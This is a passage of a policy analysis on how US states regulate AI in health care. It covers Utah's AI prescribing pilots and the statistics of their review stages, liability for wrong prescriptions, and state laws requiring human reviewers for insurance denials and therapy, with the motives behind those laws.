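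To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so Nolla can't reach the third before December 28, 2026. If the company is following the plan, physicians are still checking every prescription.

### What the first 100 cases can show

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI may still make occasional mistakes that happened not to occur. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

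(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A run of 100 cases without an error would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3%. A program that got 5% of prescriptions wrong would have less than a 1% chance of such a run. One that got 1% wrong would have a 37% chance, so the first stage could easily miss that error rate. If there were still no errors after 500 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.6%. Among 10,000 patients, a 3% error rate would mean 300 wrong prescriptions, and a 0.6% rate 60.

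But Nolla can advance with five disagreements in the first 100 cases, a result consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient.

Rare, serious harm is harder to rule out. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, Nolla would still have a 61% chance of seeing no cases in 500 patients. The monthly sample would not help much either. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, there would be about a 35% chance that the 10% sample included none of them. Nolla has to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review, but this safeguard works only if a patient notices a problem and reports it.

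These calculations assume that the physicians recognize every error and that later patients resemble the first ones. Using two reviewers helps catch more errors. If each independently caught 60% of them, together they would catch 84%. But both start from the AI's prescription, so it could lead them to miss the same errors.

For acne creams, this level of uncertainty is probably acceptable, because most mistakes would cause irritation or waste a few weeks. Doctronic's drugs can do more harm. The company could originally advance after physicians had reviewed 250 renewals in total, but this benchmark was weaker than it looked. If the renewals had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group would have had only 25 cases, and even with no errors found, the error rate in any one group could have been as high as 11%. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group, which lowers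 that limit to 1.2%.

### Who is liable for a wrong prescription

The agreements limit what the state's licensing division will do, but they do not stop patients from suing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 contract with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less if the company is a startup that could run out of money.

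Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician. The office says in its FAQ that these physicians are responsible for what the tool does and that the licensing standards that apply to them are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who serves only as the named prescriber. The promise does not apply if the provider deals directly with the patient or with another provider.

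Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a drug that interacts badly with another one, and the patient is hospitalized. If a physician had reviewed and approved the renewal, the state could probably still discipline them, because they did more than let the company use their name. Once the AI is sending renewals on its own, the named physician may face no licensing penalty. The patient could sue the company and perhaps the physician, but it is unclear how a court would apply negligence standards to software. By waiving discipline, the agreement reduces the physician's personal stake in the decision.

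### The medical board's objection and the results so far

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients.

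The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It also notes that the board is advisory and objects that board members wrote the letter outside a public meeting.

The officials were right about the first phase, but the board's concern applies more to the later phases. In the second phase, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The state offered to share data on how often physicians agreed with the AI. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

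There is little evidence yet on how well the pilots work. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock access and support for several languages.

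These results come from a period when physicians approved every request, so they do not show how safe the AI is without physician approval. In its own study, Doctronic compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care visits and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care is a different task from deciding whether to renew a long-term drug. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and the office must approve any extension.

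### Federal bills on AI prescribing

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, which generally allows pharmacists to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. That is probably one reason each AI prescription is issued under a physician's name.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner. The FDA would have to authorize the system, and a state statute would have to allow it to prescribe the drug. The bill might not cover Utah's pilots, because it is debatable whether a temporary waiver counts as permission by statute.

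Schweikert had introduced a similar bill in 2023, and it died without a vote. The House sent the 2025 version to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where it appears to have stalled. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

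## Where legislators require a human decision-maker, and why

Under most of the new state laws, only a person may deny care, make clinical judgments or conduct therapy. The laws allow software to approve care, handle paperwork and offer self-help. Utah's prescribing pilots are an exception.

| Area | A person must decide or act | Software may act alone | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance coverage | Refusals: Alabama SB 63 | Approvals: Washington SB 5395 | Texas SB 815 does not specify who must decide |
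| Clinicians' work | Clinical judgment: California AB 1979 | Scheduling: Nevada AB 406 | Indiana HB 1271 makes a person check claims submitted through AI |
| Mental health | Therapy: Maine LD 2082 | Mood journals: Colorado HB 26-1195 | Utah HB 452 allows therapy chatbots |

California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider keeps independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the rules do not cover software for appointments and payments unless those tasks require a license. Legislators based this distinction between clinical and administrative work on licensing law.

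States do not require a licensed professional in some other cases. California's AB 3030 lets a clinic send patients unreviewed AI-written medical advice if the clinic adds a disclaimer. Illinois requires a person to provide peer support, but that person does not need a license.

### The harm from a wrong refusal

In arguing for SB 1120, Senator Becker said that wrongful denials can lead to "serious health consequences, and even death", according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. The insurance laws concentrate on refusals, and Iowa's also covers offers of a lesser service, because these decisions can harm patients, while a wrong approval usually costs only the insurer. Leaving out approvals also saves clinicians a lot of work. Medicare Advantage insurers have a 12% refusal rate for nursing facilities. At that rate, clinicians would have about eight times as many files if they had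 to decide every request instead of only refusals.

A wrong approval can also hurt a patient, for example if she has spinal surgery she didn't need. Legislators can tolerate that risk because her own doctor, a licensed clinician, has already recommended the surgery. An automatic refusal would override that doctor's judgment.

Much of the pattern follows from a rule that software may confirm a clinician's judgment but not override or replace it. The therapy bans fit this rule because a chatbot that works alone has no clinician's judgment to confirm. Doctronic's renewals in Utah fit it fairly well, since a clinician wrote the original prescription. Nolla's new acne prescriptions and the therapy chatbots that Utah allows do not fit it.

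The harm explanation does not fit administrative refusals well. A patient whose insurer rejects an incomplete form may go without care or pay for it herself, as may a patient whose insurer finds the care unnecessary. Administrative reasons were five times as common as medical necessity in the HealthCare.gov data, yet the laws let software issue those refusals. The explanation also does not predict the therapy bans, which take a service away from people who might get no other treatment.

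### Someone to answer for the decision

Representative Julie Willoughby, the Republican who sponsored Arizona's HB 2175, said that a denial should come from someone with "the training and ethical duty to put patients first", Fox News reported. She contrasted a licensed physician with "an anonymous program".

Her argument predicts the laws that link a refusal to a named person, such as Iowa's requirement of a signed statement and California's older requirement to give the treating doctor the reviewer's telephone number. It also predicts Illinois's rule that therapists are responsible for everything their AI tools produce. It may even explain why Utah puts a physician's name on prescriptions that no physician has seen.

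Other laws are hard to reconcile with a demand for accountability. Utah's SB 319 does not expressly require the person who first refuses a request to be licensed. Georgia requires only that a clinical peer participate, and Alabama lets an insurer satisfy its main duties with a company representative's attestation. Legislators who mainly wanted accountability could also have made companies pay for their software's mistakes, but few did. Vermont does let private parties sue companies that break its therapy ban.

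### Distrust of insurers

KFF (2025) found that 73% of the public, including 57% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, consider insurers' delays and denials a major problem. In KFF's *People View Prior Authorization as Greatest Burden in Navigating the Health System* (2026), 32% called prior authorization a major burden, compared with 23% for understanding their bills and 20% for getting appointments. KFF Health News cites a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, with little difference between the parties.

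The votes are consistent with those polls. No California legislator voted against SB 1120. Arizona's legislature passed HB 2175 almost unanimously, and a Democratic governor signed it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed restricting AI in claims processing, and Democratic-led Maryland has done so. Still, the polls measure anger at denials and worry about AI separately, so they don't show how much voters care about having a licensed reviewer.

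Distrust of insurers explains several provisions that a general fear of AI would not. Arizona's law applies whether or not the insurer uses AI. Indiana and Illinois restrict downcoding, and Nebraska forbids paying review companies by their volume of denials. Doctors also get more freedom to use AI than insurers do. Texas bars insurers from using software to refuse coverage, even "partly", but lets physicians use AI to diagnose patients if they review the records it creates.

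Distrust is probably not the whole explanation, however, because legislators left the decision to people whom the insurer employs or hires. Legislators acting only on distrust would more naturally have chosen an independent physician, but patients generally have to appeal before one reviews their case.

Distrust of insurers also can't explain the therapy bans. Chatbot companies have a profit motive too, but many of their users trust the product. According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 65% of people who used AI for health information said in an early 2026 KFF poll that they did so partly because they found it as reliable as a health care provider. People who already use AI are more likely than others to think so, but they are also the people a ban affects most.

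### Professions protecting their work

Illinois's licensing department was open about this motive. Its announcement of the therapy ban promised to protect patients while "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", as IDFPR put it. In California, bills from 2024 and 2026 show how different professions' interests diverge:

| California bill | Whose use of AI it limits | Sponsors | Physicians' associations | Outcome |
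|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 (2024) | Insurers | California Medical Association | Sponsored it | Signed |
| SB 903 (2026) | Therapists, their employers and chatbot companies | Therapists' associations and a health workers' union | Opposed it | Vetoed |
| AB 1979 (2026) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | California Nurses Association | Opposed it in committee | Signed |
| AB 2575 (2026) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | California Nurses Association and a labor federation | Opposed it | Vetoed |

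California's SB 903 resembled Illinois's ban. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026) lists the California Medical Association among the bill's opponents, who argued that clinicians should be free to decide when to use AI for more than background support. By June, the medical association and the state's hospitals had only "a couple of remaining concerns", according to the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026).

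A California Assembly analysis lists physicians' groups among the opponents of AB 1979. These groups wanted a human check on insurers' software but opposed similar rules for their own software.

Job protection explains the therapy bans better than it explains the insurance laws. A chatbot competes directly with a therapist, while SB 1120 mainly preserves work for the relatively few clinicians who review cases for insurers. Other doctors benefit because their requests become harder to refuse. The insurance laws also let software approve requests, which could eliminate much of nurse reviewers' routine work. But Illinois's act and SB 903 both exempt peer counselors and clergy, which a profession determined to keep out competitors would be unlikely to do.

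A bill with professional backing can still be vetoed. California's SB 903 passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he considered its restrictions too broad. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected, for example, to requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening results.

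Newsom had political reasons both to support and to resist AI regulation. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had linked their support for any Newsom presidential campaign to nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. A Sacramento lobbyist told KFF Health News that the governor also wants to protect the tax revenue the state gets from technology stocks.

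Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 636, which would have required reviewers of private employers' workers' compensation cases to hold California licenses. In his veto message, in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), he objected that there was a "lack of data" to justify the change. That was a fair objection, but it applied equally to SB 1120, which he signed the same year, because nobody had compared insurers' wrongful denials with and without automation.

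### Building on existing law

Legislators often build on existing statutes. California added SB 1120's rules to two laws on utilization review, and AB 489 extended the state's bans on false professional titles. Nevada reused its definitions of the mental health professions. MultiState classifies the Tennessee and Idaho laws on AI's claims to be a therapist as professional licensing laws.

Legislators' habit of building on existing law explains their treatment of administrative refusals better than any theory about their motives. The human-review provisions in utilization review law concern medical necessity, so an amendment to them doesn't cover refusals over missing forms, however harmful those refusals are. The habit also helps explain the exemption for self-help materials such as diaries, which people have never needed a license to sell.

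Convenience can't explain why legislators acted at all, and some states chose a more difficult approach. Illinois and Rhode Island passed separate acts on AI in therapy, and Utah created an office that can waive its licensing rules.

Existing law shaped both groups of statutes, but legislators seem to have had different motives for each. Distrust of insurers best explains the coverage laws. The therapy bans stem more from the view that only licensed professionals should provide treatment, a restriction that protects both clients and therapists' jobs.

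### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely specify that person's purpose. They describe nine roles, and one person may fill several:

- **Corrective:** fix errors, adjust for individual circumstances and counter bias
- **Resilience:** take over or stop the system when it fails
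- **Justificatory:** give reasons for the decision
- **Dignitary:** treat the people affected as more than data
- **Accountability:** bear legal or moral responsibility
- **Stand-in:** show that somebody has responded to the risk, whether or not the response works
- **Friction:** slow the system down
- **Warm body:** keep a human in a job
- **Interface:** help people deal with the system

The insurance laws require a reviewer mainly to correct the software's mistakes. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1120 gives an example of an error that clinical knowledge could catch. A hospital tested software that sorted pneumonia patients by risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. In the hospital's past data, these patients had been less likely to die, but only because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them extra care. A physician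 would probably see the mistake if the patient's file mentioned the asthma.

Some evidence suggests that adding a person can help. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a Michigan program that accused people of unemployment fraud and took money from their wages without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. Review may not account for the whole improvement, since the two groups of cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate is still terrible.

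Some statutes also give the human reviewer other roles. In Iowa, the reviewer must justify the decision in a signed statement of reasons. Arizona's requirement to review each denial individually slows denials down, whereas almost nothing slowed Cigna's batch refusals. Georgia requires a peer to participate, but that peer could easily become the decision-maker in name only. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen required a human to sign off but didn't specify what that meant.

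Concern for dignity plays a larger part in the therapy laws. Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 903, said that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". On that view, a chatbot therapist would be objectionable even if its replies were as good as a human's. Better trial results would weaken the claim that a ban protects clients from harm, but they would not settle the argument for everyone.

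### Power, information, judgment and time

According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price, people can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. California's SB 1120 gives reviewers the power to decide and requires them to consider some of the information. Their license or specialty is supposed to provide the judgment. But the state insurance laws don't guarantee enough time, and most don't guarantee access to the original records.

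A reviewer without those things may become a "moral crumple zone" (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may take the blame and protect the technology, even though they had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A stuck valve was draining the reactor's cooling water, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level and thought there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. In early coverage, journalists blamed human error and paid less attention to the control room's design and the managers who had neglected maintenance. If an AI-written summary left out the stairs, the hip patient's reviewer would be in a similar position and might in good faith refuse her stay.

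*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how human oversight fails, warns that these failures are often beyond the overseer's control. It recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how the process works instead of making the overseer a scapegoat.

So far, the main lawsuits over insurers' algorithms have been against the companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. The doctors still help protect the technology, because UnitedHealth cites their role when it defends its nH Predict algorithm. Therapists in Illinois are more exposed because they are responsible for the AI tools they use. The spring 2026 version of SB 903 divided responsibility more fairly. If an employer required a therapist to use an AI tool, the employer would be responsible for ensuring that the tool's use complied with the act, and the therapist would be responsible for using it in a clinically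 appropriate way.

California's AB 2575 addressed the problem most directly. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, the bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, described a "double bind" in which health workers get blamed for following a wrong recommendation but risk retaliation for overriding one. The bill would have barred employers from punishing patient-care workers solely for overriding or relying on the software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It would also have prevented a company that built or used the AI from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

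In *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), the California Hospital Association replied that AI only assists clinicians and does not make care decisions. That describes how hospitals intend to use AI, but it doesn't help a nurse whose manager expects her to follow the AI's recommendation. Newsom vetoed AB 2575 because he thought the state's Labor Commissioner lacked the expertise to decide disputes about clinical standards. According to Nonalgorithmic, his veto message did not address the limit on companies' defenses. California's clinicians will therefore have a stronger claim to independent judgment under AB 1979, but not the protections that AB 2575 would have given them for exercising it.

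AB 2575 would probably not have covered an insurer's medical director, because it protected workers who provide direct patient care. Nebraska bans rewarding or penalizing reviewers for how many denials they issue, which appears to be the closest protection in the insurance laws. That ban might not stop a review company from dismissing a physician for reading files too slowly.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that regulators could require organizations that use these systems to specify what they expect the human to do. California's insurance department already requires insurers to file their actual review procedures. It could also ask whether reviewers are there to catch the software's errors and, if so, how many files each reviewer gets a day.
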